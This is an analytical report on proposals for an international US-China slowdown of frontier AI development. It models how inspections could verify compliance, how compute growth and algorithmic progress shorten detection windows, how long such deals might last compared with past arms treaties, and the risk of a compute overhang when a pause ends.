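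Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described modest aims for the talks, which were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict advanced chip sales to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

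None of these points limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still matter to a later slowdown, because a government that learns about the other side's accidents has more reason to think both sides fear losing control. The chip restrictions would help the United States slow down alone, but they make it harder to persuade Beijing to join a slowdown.

### What would have to change

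In the United States, the most direct way to get a joint slowdown would be an order or law that binds every frontier company. In both models, this would work even if companies stayed as selfish as they are now. Companies in the middle case would welcome a rule that made their rivals slow down too, and the statements of September and November suggest that several companies are in that position. The obstacle is that the administration prefers voluntary measures. A serious accident or pressure from inside the companies might change that. According to the Axios article, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

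Without a law requiring a slowdown, the companies would need permission to agree on one among themselves. American competition law restricts agreements by which rivals hold back their products, and Amodei wants the government to waive it for agreements on the pace of AI development (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) gives legal advice on the risk. Gan thinks regulators could treat standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Samuel Hammond proposes a consortium under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects some agreements between companies from antitrust claims when the government approves them. The consortium would share safety practices, pay for outside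 evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond would address China only after the American companies had solved their own coordination problem.

Ali Dasdan is among those who argue that joint restraint will not happen. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) claims that AI development has all the features of a coordination failure that is hard to escape. There are many actors, each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, everyone ends up worse off, and nobody can enforce an agreement. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in eight respects and finds it harder to control in every one. For example, the same AI serves both armies and businesses, it has no good substitute, and he thinks compliance is impossible to verify. He points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats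 discussed limits on such weapons.

Drones are a poor guide to whether fear of losing control would slow AI, because a country that builds more drones does not risk losing control of them all. Dasdan also assumes that pressing ahead is always advantageous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that this stops being true once companies think the danger is high enough. His view that entry is cheap and verification impossible fits poorly with frontier models, because training them takes large numbers of chips from a few suppliers. His argument about enforcement is stronger. The American government can punish an American company that breaks a rule, but no higher authority can punish the American or Chinese government. An agreement between the two would last only as long as each thought it could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

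## What wears an agreement down: growing compute, better algorithms and secret projects

Even if both sides keep their promises, a country can lose the time it needs to respond to cheating, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. Any secret project would also continue. A sudden break from the agreement could therefore succeed much faster after a few years than at the beginning.

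### Growing compute

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries that pause together, one six months behind the other. Both continue their safety research, and the capability gap between them stays the same. But compute doubles every six months, which doubles each country's research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has the same models but more chips, so it needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

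The response window is the time the leader has to discover such a programme and restart its own before the follower overtakes it. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, the same as the estimated time China would need to catch up after an American halt. It falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. The window would shrink faster if the follower relied entirely on its own research, because extra chips do not speed up the progress it gets from the leader.

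A fixed standard for inspections therefore stops working. Suppose the agreement promises that inspectors will find any secret programme within a year. If a programme starts in month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

Gan then asks how long two self-interested governments would keep paying for inspections. In the model, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the future is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race.

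| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Inspections can change this:

1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating is then a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. It stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent.
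2. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to find secret programmes at a rate of about 3.2 percent a month to reach that 32 percent. A shorter window requires a higher rate.
3. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will pay at most that much for inspections. At the price in the example, this buys a rate of about 5.6 percent a month.
4. At 5.6 percent a month, inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32 percent chance. Once the window is shorter than that, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth. This happens at month 18.9.

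| Month of the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Gain left after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | −0.30 |

This standard of deterrence is fairly weak, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To catch nine in ten cheats within the window, inspectors would need about six times the detection rate, which would cost more than the agreement is worth even on its first day.

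Other assumptions move the end date a long way in both directions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
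| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth it |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. With half-price inspections, the agreement still holds at month 31.8. After that date, a cheat could not catch up before the pause ended, so the calculation no longer applies.

Verified safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's takeoff model, the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause and the development that follows is about a third lower if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game makes cooperation more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for inspections. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost.

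Plan A's pause would last five years, which is past the last date in the table. If the same equations still hold, the window at month 48 would be about two months. Inspections would then have to cost less than a third of what they cost in the main example.

### How much the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The risks in the game are also much milder than those in the takeoff model, where a race that begins when the pause would have started carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader who catches a rival cheating would rather let it continue than race. No amount of inspection deters cheating, because nobody believes the leader would restart. About six months of safety research lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat of restarting credible, and the agreement then holds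 only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

If full-speed development carries a lower risk of 25 percent, the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement is worth its cost for only a few days. Halving the price of inspections extends this to 5.3 months. In this model, an agreement lasts longest when governments are frightened enough to pay for inspections but not so frightened that they would refuse to race again.

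In the model, the leader's position also counts as lost once the follower passes the frozen frontier. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the frontier. But the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after restarting, at month 39.6, because the follower no longer has anyone to copy and its own research is slow. If only arriving first mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage. The shrinking window matters most if a country could use a temporary lead, for example in a military or cyber conflict.

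Two further assumptions make the window shrink faster than it might under a real agreement. The first is that compute grows at the same speed whatever the countries agree, although governments could limit chip production or companies might buy fewer chips during a pause. The second is that a cheating country can secretly use its whole research programme, whereas under Plan A a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to find.

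### Better algorithms

Governments can count chips, but they also need to know how much computing those chips can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks alignment is very far from solved and wants a halt that could last decades.

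The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms weaken all three limits because developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A group that today needs 100,000 chips to build a dangerous system would need about 33,000 after one year and about 400 after five. An agreement that limited projects to fewer than 100,000 chips would have to lower the limit just as fast.

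Nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve under an agreement, so the next table shows several possible rates. The last column shows when the 16 chips anyone could own would be enough.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after 2 years | Chips needed after 5 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 25,000 | 3,100 | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 11,000 | 410 | 8 years |
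| 5-fold | 4,000 | 32 | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 1 | 4 years |

An agreement can try to slow this down by restricting research as well as training. One critic of Plan A expects regulation to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. A twofold slowdown would cut the rate from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, and the 100,000 chips would fall to 6,400 after five years. Another reader thinks 90 percent of that progress depends on large amounts of compute. If an agreement stopped all of that 90 percent, the number would fall only to about 58,000. The two guesses differ by a factor of nine, so how long a compute limit lasts depends mostly on how well governments can restrict research.

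Scher and colleagues propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Counting chips is much easier than finding out what researchers are thinking about, and some of the banned work would overlap with ordinary machine learning.

The draft also lets member countries change the thresholds later, which would deal with moderate progress. Its strict limit of 10²⁴ operations is already a little below what it took to train some models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could match it within the limit after about 15 months.

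But lower limits bring more people under inspection. To watch clusters of a few dozen chips, governments would have to watch universities and small companies, and eventually private homes. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university department. He thinks governments can slow the improvement with little disruption, but could stop it only with authoritarian measures or by slowing economic growth. He thinks they should finish what they want to do with an agreement within a few decades.

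In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they believed their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a compute limit based on 2025 algorithms would already have lost two thirds of its strength by late 2026.

### Secret projects

The AI Futures Project expects governments to trace all but 1.5 percent of existing chips. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers a worst case in which China hides that share of its chips and uses them all to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to achieve runaway improvement and a decisive advantage.

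The group's median estimate is that a well-run Chinese project could divert 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute, assuming the project begins a year before the deal and avoids giving the United States clear evidence of it. The group sees an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent. These estimates are not directly comparable with Alexander's 1.5 percent, which is a share of China's chips. The group thinks an American project could divert about as much but has studied that less closely.

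In Plan A's scenario for 2029, the world has AI chips equivalent to about 200 million H100s, and companies use about half of them for AI research. In one version of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, so open research has 200 times as much compute.

Gan's equations give a rough idea of what that means. If one leading developer has a quarter of the open research compute, the secret project would work at about a seventh of that developer's speed, because research speed rises with the square root of compute. Without more chips, the project would need about 19 years to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI, compared with 18 months for the developer at full speed.

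Better algorithms would shorten this estimate considerably. If published research made every chip three times as effective each year, the same project would need only about four and a half years. If it made them 1.5 times as effective each year, the project would need a little under eight. The group's figure of more than a decade therefore depends on governments slowing algorithmic progress or keeping much of it from the project. Plan A would publish nearly all research, so it relies on slowing progress.

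One of Plan A's co-authors personally estimates a chance of about 20 percent that a secret project overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force the other side to act. The estimate accounts for the possibility that neither government would attempt a large project. The co-author thinks the deal is more likely to fail because governments abandon it. But the outcome would be slightly worse if a secret project overtook it, because the country that cheated would be ahead.

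A secret project is more dangerous if the deal comes late. A member of the group says the risk looks low if the deal begins about a year before the Automated Coder, as in the scenario. A project that began with models already able to do most AI research would need much less time. The scenario projects that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring technology will make everyone very confident that no secret project exists. If those tools improve less than hoped, the uncertainty would remain throughout the pause.

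Trade records suggest that chips are being smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 per H100, that is roughly 100,000 H100s, a fifth of the secret project's supply in the scenario. This happened under American export controls that China had no duty to help enforce. Ordinary customs data revealed the gap, which supports the AI Futures Project's claim that sales records can help trace chips.

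A secret project could also use newly made chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even 1 percent of Nvidia's output is comparable to the 0.5 percent that a secret project might divert, so Plan A has good reason to put inspectors in chip factories as well as data centres.

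A secret project that built a stronger AI would not necessarily win. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A argues that the AI would probably still have to build robots, factories and weapons, which other countries would notice and could bomb. The construction would be harder to hide in a world without advanced chips and robots than in Plan A's fast-growing economy. The argument is weaker if the AI could do decisive damage through computer networks alone, which would require no new factories.

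### Whether monitoring is ready

Many sceptics think an international slowdown has to wait for better monitoring technology, which might take years of research. Governments would refuse monitoring that revealed their companies' secrets, and the devices that could check AI work without revealing them are not yet reliable against a state determined to cheat.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues, by contrast, that American and Chinese inspectors could start working inside each other's leading AI companies now. They could enter offices and data centres, and read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. The companies already keep most of these records, and many also record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

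Such inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. They could check whether the jobs using the most compute are capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or compare a model before and after its later stages of training and block its release if its abilities had grown too much. Meanwhile, the governments would develop better devices. AI Frontiers points to the American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

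According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start counting chips in declared data centres and set up cameras to confirm that the chips stay there, as long as governments let them in. That would verify where declared chips are, which is simpler than judging what thousands of researchers are doing with them.

Access to declared sites also cannot prove that no undeclared site exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of verifying negative claims and the conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges, but concludes that verification "may be workable". Friedman doubts that any such system can work without trust. Each country would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the rules for classifying research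 and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. These objections apply to human inspectors as much as to devices.

NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, raises the more basic objection that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a fair criticism of any agreement that tries to count AI systems. But chips and chip factories can be counted, and most pacing proposals would count them. Talent is harder to cap, so the objection is stronger if small teams can greatly improve algorithms.

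The dispute over readiness is largely about the value of the secrets inspectors would see. AI Frontiers argues that a country would lose little by admitting inspectors, because foreign spies can already steal most of what AI companies know. A government that thinks it can secure its companies has more to lose, and the AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown would give American companies time to secure themselves. Gan's example includes only the resources spent on monitoring, though he acknowledges that transparency can also harm security. If lost secrets doubled the total cost, the two countries in his example would never sign.

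The timing of these costs favours starting with human inspectors. In Gan's example, the countries could accept inspections costing about 1.7 times the assumed amount at the beginning, when the response window is longest. By month 24, the cost would have to be about half that initial maximum. Alexander expects monitoring devices to take one or two years to develop. If that is right, and the devices reveal much less than inspectors who see everything, governments could have this less costly method before the agreement needed it. If development took four years, they would have to rely on human inspectors for most of a five-year pause.

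## Forecasts of how many years an international slowdown would last

Suggested lengths for an international slowdown range from a year or two to several decades, but the figures measure different things. Some are how long a person wants a slowdown to last, others are how much later superintelligence would arrive, and only a few are forecasts of how long governments would keep to a deal. All are personal judgments by people who propose slowdowns or debate them online.

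In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, says development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Supporters of Plan S, the AI Futures Project's name for a nearly complete halt, want longer. Scher and colleagues also want longer, and would keep their agreement in force until developers can build superintelligence safely.

| Who | When | Figure | What it measures |
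|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2026 | An extra year or two | Time that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk, if developers gain it before AI reaches critical levels of capability |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | "Years and potentially decades" | Time that an international agreement could buy |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | 10 years | Delay of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, if the United States and China follow Plan A |
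| Larsen, in Axios | July 2026 | "Maybe a decade or so" | Time that he wants development to take |
| Astral Codex Ten | July 2026 | A decade or two | Time in which governments should finish what they want to do with a deal |
| A Plan A co-author | 2026 | About a 50% chance of failure or serious decline within 10 years | How long an international slowdown would hold once it began |
| A participant in an online discussion | Undated | At most 5 to 10 years | How long a slowdown that started today would stay stable |
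| A participant in the discussion of Plan A | 2026 | 15 to 30 years | Time gained if governments heavily restrict the supply of compute |
| The same discussion | 2026 | More than 25 years | Aim of some supporters of Plan S |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Potentially decades | Time that a halt might have to last |

The two estimates of how long a slowdown would last are among the shorter ones. By these estimates, a ten-year slowdown would be about as likely to fail as to succeed, and one lasting several decades would need much better luck or a much stronger agreement.

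### How limits on compute could buy 15 to 30 years

Plan A lets compute grow and tries to hold back algorithms. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead have governments heavily restrict the supply of chips while algorithms keep improving, though much more slowly. The participant thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

One commenter gives a simple way to estimate how much time governments would gain by freezing the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that each year training compute grew four- to fivefold and algorithms became about three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 13-fold. Under a freeze, only the threefold improvement would remain, which is about 42 percent of the old speed on a logarithmic scale. If dangerous AI had been five years away, it would be nearly 12 years away under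 the freeze, a gain of about seven years.

The next table extends that calculation to cases where the limits also slow algorithmic progress. Each cell gives the number of years gained.

| Time until dangerous AI without limits | Algorithms keep improving at full speed (3-fold a year) | Half speed (1.7-fold a year) | Quarter speed (1.3-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| 3 years | 4.1 | 11 | 25 |
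| 5 years | 6.8 | 19 | 42 |

A gain of 15 to 30 years is therefore possible if dangerous AI is three years away and algorithmic progress slows to 20–40% of its former speed. Gaining that much time would be much harder if dangerous AI is only a year away, as it might be by the time governments sign an agreement.

The calculation leaves out some important effects. AI systems that do research could find better algorithms faster, which would shorten the time gained. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and might run out of easy improvements, which would lengthen it. The commenter doubts that algorithms can keep improving indefinitely, because a model has to take in a certain amount of information during training.

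### An even chance of failure within ten years

One of Plan A's co-authors estimated the chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years. Another co-author rounds the estimate to 50 percent, and Friedman cites a figure of 48 percent from the group's analysis.

Some arithmetic shows what 50 percent would mean if the risk were the same every year:

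- The yearly risk would be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7 percent.
- The chance of lasting five years would be 0.5^(5/10), or about 71 percent.
- The slowdown would last an average of about 7.2 of the ten years, counting a deal that survives the whole period as ten. This is 10 × (1 − 0.5)/ln 2.

At that rate, a deal signed in 2029 would have a 66 percent chance of lasting until Plan A's pause begins in 2035, and a 47 percent chance of lasting until 2040. It would have about an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years, the minimum some supporters of Plan S want. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a deal would need a yearly risk of only 2.7 percent.

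These figures leave out most of the danger from secret projects. The second co-author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or forces the other side to act, at about 20 percent. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years is 40 percent. It could be as low as 30 percent if they never occur together, or as high as 50 percent if every such secret project would also count as a breakdown.

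### Why the yearly risk may change

The risk could rise over time, because a country that breaks the deal has more chips and better algorithms each year. In Gan's main example, inspections stop being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Leaders and the balance of power also change, and Friedman argues that monitoring cannot keep a government in a deal that no longer serves its interests.

The risk that a deal collapses could also be highest at the start. The AI Futures Project warns that if countries have not prepared for an international deal, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Companies would lose much of their income while inspectors were still learning their jobs. If the deal survived this period, the risk might fall as monitoring and lie detectors improved.

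Plan A also gives people a reason to keep the deal. In the story, AI makes the economy grow so fast that the American government can pay every citizen $25,000 in 2033, and far more later. The economy would grow more slowly under a near-total halt, so voters would have less to lose if their government abandoned it.

Some of the risk would come at particular moments, such as the start of a new American presidential term. A deal signed in 2029 would face two of these before 2040, in January 2033 and January 2037. If all of the ten-year risk came at those two points, the deal would be safe for almost four years and then have a 29 percent chance of failing at each one.

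Finally, nobody knows how sturdy such a deal would be. If it is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 2 percent yearly risk of collapse, or fragile, with a yearly risk of about 16 percent, its chance of lasting ten years is still 50 percent. But a fragile deal would probably fail early, so each year that a deal survives is evidence that it is sturdy.

The table compares this case with a constant risk and a risk that rises steadily from zero. All three match the same ten-year estimate.

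| Pattern of risk | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Average years out of the first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 87% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 7.2 |
| Rises steadily from zero | 97% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 8.1 |
| Either sturdy or fragile | 84% | 67% | 50% | 35% | 6.9 |

How the risk of the agreement collapsing changes over time matters little for a two-year slowdown but a great deal for a 20-year one. Someone who wants a halt lasting decades has to believe that this risk will fall or that it is low from the start.

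A deal might also end by mistake. Under Plan A, each country could force the destruction of the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. The discussion following the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this threat with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can show that a country has launched missiles, but evidence of a dangerous AI project would probably reach governments through experts who disagree with one another. Friedman adds that a country afraid of losing its data centres might act first during a false alarm. The threat could still help the deal last, since neither side would want to lose so much, but it makes a misunderstanding more damaging.

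### How long arms agreements have lasted

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases his advice to finish within a decade or two partly on past arms control. He points out that the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The table lists four other well-known agreements and the years each was in effect.

| Agreement | Start and end | Why it ended | Cheating |
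|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew, having given notice in 1934 | Some Italian and Japanese cruisers were heavier than the treaty allowed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences | The Soviet Union built a banned radar and admitted it in 1989 |
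| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975–present | Still in force | The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking the treaty | The United States said that Russia had deployed a banned missile, which Russia denied |
| START I | 1994–2009 | It expired on schedule, and New START followed 14 months later | No major breach of its limits came to light |
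| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026 | The United States accused Russia of refusing inspections |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States left | Inspectors reported no major breach before the American withdrawal |

Six of the seven treaties lasted at least ten years, but that record isn't directly comparable to the even chance estimated for an AI slowdown. The seven are famous treaties that governments had already brought into force, and short-lived or failed agreements are easier to forget. In the AI estimate, a serious decline within ten years also counts as failure. By that standard the Biological Weapons Convention failed from the beginning, because one of its main members violated it throughout its first 17 years.

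Most of these agreements ended because a government no longer wanted them. Japan wanted a larger navy, the United States wanted missile defences, and a new American president disliked the Iran deal. Only the INF Treaty ended with cheating as the stated reason. The ABM Treaty survived for 13 years after the Soviet Union admitted building the radar. This supports the Plan A co-author's view that governments are more likely to abandon a deal than to be overtaken by a secret project.

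Governments might be much less tolerant of cheating on AI, because a secret AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage, whereas one banned radar did not threaten American survival. NIPP expects China to cheat the way it says China has repeatedly cheated on trade agreements, by accepting the benefits and using its power to block enforcement while countries that enforce treaties through their courts bear the costs. In a slowdown, though, the main benefit to China would be American restraint, which the United States could withdraw. NIPP's objection is therefore strongest if the United States could not detect the cheating in time.

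An unlimited term has done little to make a treaty last. The ABM and INF treaties both had one, but either side could leave on six months' notice. Article XV of the draft treaty against superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also combines an unlimited term with a right to withdraw, but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing country would have to help an international agency certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. A country leaving in order to build such AI would have a strong reason to refuse.

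### What changes when a technology gets cheaper

Battleships took years to build in shipyards that rivals could watch. Nuclear warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are still hard to make. Training the most capable AI systems is similar for now, because inspectors can count the chips it requires.

Biological weapons are harder to control because a programme needs little space and much of its equipment is also used in medicine. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme largely from people who had worked in it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so the Soviet case shows how badly a treaty can fail without inspections, but it is not evidence of how an AI agreement with inspections would fare.

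As algorithms improve and a dangerous system needs fewer chips, AI could become harder to monitor, less like warships and more like biological weapons. If so, the history of nuclear treaties is a reasonable guide to the political risks for as long as an AI deal lasts, but it is a guide to the difficulty of detecting cheating only in the deal's early years.

The Washington treaty also shows how competition can move to whatever an agreement doesn't limit. The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but only the size of individual cruisers, so navies competed by building more cruisers. If an AI agreement limited only compute, companies would put more effort into algorithms. Plan A would also regulate algorithms to try to prevent this, while the proposal for heavier compute limits would allow some of this shift in exchange for rules that are easier to enforce.

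An AI slowdown would also cost its members more than most arms treaties did. The United States could give up some missiles without slowing its economy, but restricting AI would affect its most valuable companies. Governments might therefore leave a slowdown sooner, unless they feared AI more than earlier governments feared the weapons they limited.

### Combining the chance of a deal with its length

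These duration estimates all assume that governments make a deal. Friedman reports that Plan A's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. The estimate in Rodriguez and Cox's interview is 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it, and the broader wording may explain the difference. The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing have not covered how fast AI should develop.

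Governments can take a long time to agree, as they did on nuclear weapons. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the first treaties limiting American and Soviet arsenals came in 1972.

The next table shows the chance of a deal multiplied by its expected length, again assuming a constant 6.7 percent yearly risk once the deal begins.

| Chance that governments make a deal | Chance of a deal that lasts 5 years | Chance of a deal that lasts 10 years | Average years gained over the deal's first 10 |
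|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.5% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 7% | 5% | 0.7 |
| 20% | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 35% | 25% | 3.6 |

The average combines a 10 percent chance of a deal that gains about seven years with a 90 percent chance of no deal and no time gained, so it is not a forecast of either outcome.

At these odds, work on getting a deal matters more than work on making it last. If a deal has a 10 percent chance, doubling that chance raises the expected length of the slowdown from 0.7 years to 1.4, while removing all risk of breakdown raises it only to 1.0. A more durable deal could still add more than this if it made governments more willing to sign.

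Asking for less time could also make a deal more likely. Under the same yearly risk, a two-year deal would last 1.9 years on average. It would need a 39 percent chance of happening to give the same expected length of slowdown as a ten-year deal with a 10 percent chance, and a five-year deal would need a 17 percent chance. This comparison treats every year as equally valuable, although ten consecutive years might allow research that two years would not.

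The chance of a deal and its length also affect each other. A frightening accident could make governments quicker to sign and slower to leave. A vague agreement would be easier both to sign and to abandon. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leaders. The Iran deal had no such protection in the United States, because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty and the next president could leave it on his own authority.

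## What happens when a slowdown ends

Chip factories would probably keep working during a slowdown, so companies would end it with far more compute than they had at the start. If the rules ended suddenly, companies could use all the new chips for training and research at once. AI might then improve faster than if nobody had slowed down. People call this stored-up capacity an overhang. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts proposes measuring it by how much more training compute companies could use if the rules allowed it.

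In Gan's models, compute doubles every six months, so a company that restarts after a two-year pause has 16 times as much compute as when it stopped. By the square-root rule, it restarts at four times its old speed. The table applies the same formulas to a company that pauses at the Automated Coder and then develops AI at full speed. Without a pause, the company's takeoff period lasts 18 months.

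| Length of the pause | Growth in compute during the pause | Takeoff period after the pause | Net delay of top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 1 month | 43 months |

Top-expert AI still arrives later in every row, but the delay is shorter than the pause, and people have less time to react once development resumes. After a two-year pause, companies would complete the final stretch, which accounts for three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario, in about six weeks instead of three months. The figures for long pauses are probably too low, because some experiments take weeks no matter how many chips a company has.

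### The argument of 2023 and the historical record

Belrose (2023) raised this objection before the current proposals were made. *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. In Gan's models, the same 16-fold growth takes only two years because companies also spend much more on chips.

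Nora Belrose expected that ending a pause suddenly would cause a jump in capability, leaving researchers too little time to find and fix problems in each new system. She thought lifting it gradually would only partly help, because the hardware companies could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if companies return to the old trend, but the return could take a long time. If a government released a 16-fold overhang over ten years, it would add about 32 percent a year to the growth in usable compute.

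Belrose also thought AI would improve gradually if nobody interfered. Many forecasters now expect very fast progress once AI automates AI research, with or without a pause. Anyone who agrees has less reason to oppose a pause on her grounds, because the gradual progress she wanted to protect may not happen anyway.

The main reply to concerns about a jump in AI progress after a slowdown is that such jumps are rare in other technologies. A researcher at AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something outside a technology halted it, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports only one case that came close. World War II stopped the land speed record from rising in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from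 1963, but the rapid gains lasted two years and did not quite reach the old trend.

The researcher suggests three reasons why catch-up is rare: governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and makers of the main input lose a customer. The researcher concludes that an overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation.

This is weak evidence about AI. The search covered hundreds of graphs, but very few of the technologies went through a pause of the right kind, so it found few tests of the idea and one partial success. A reader of the AI Impacts post also pointed out that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper.

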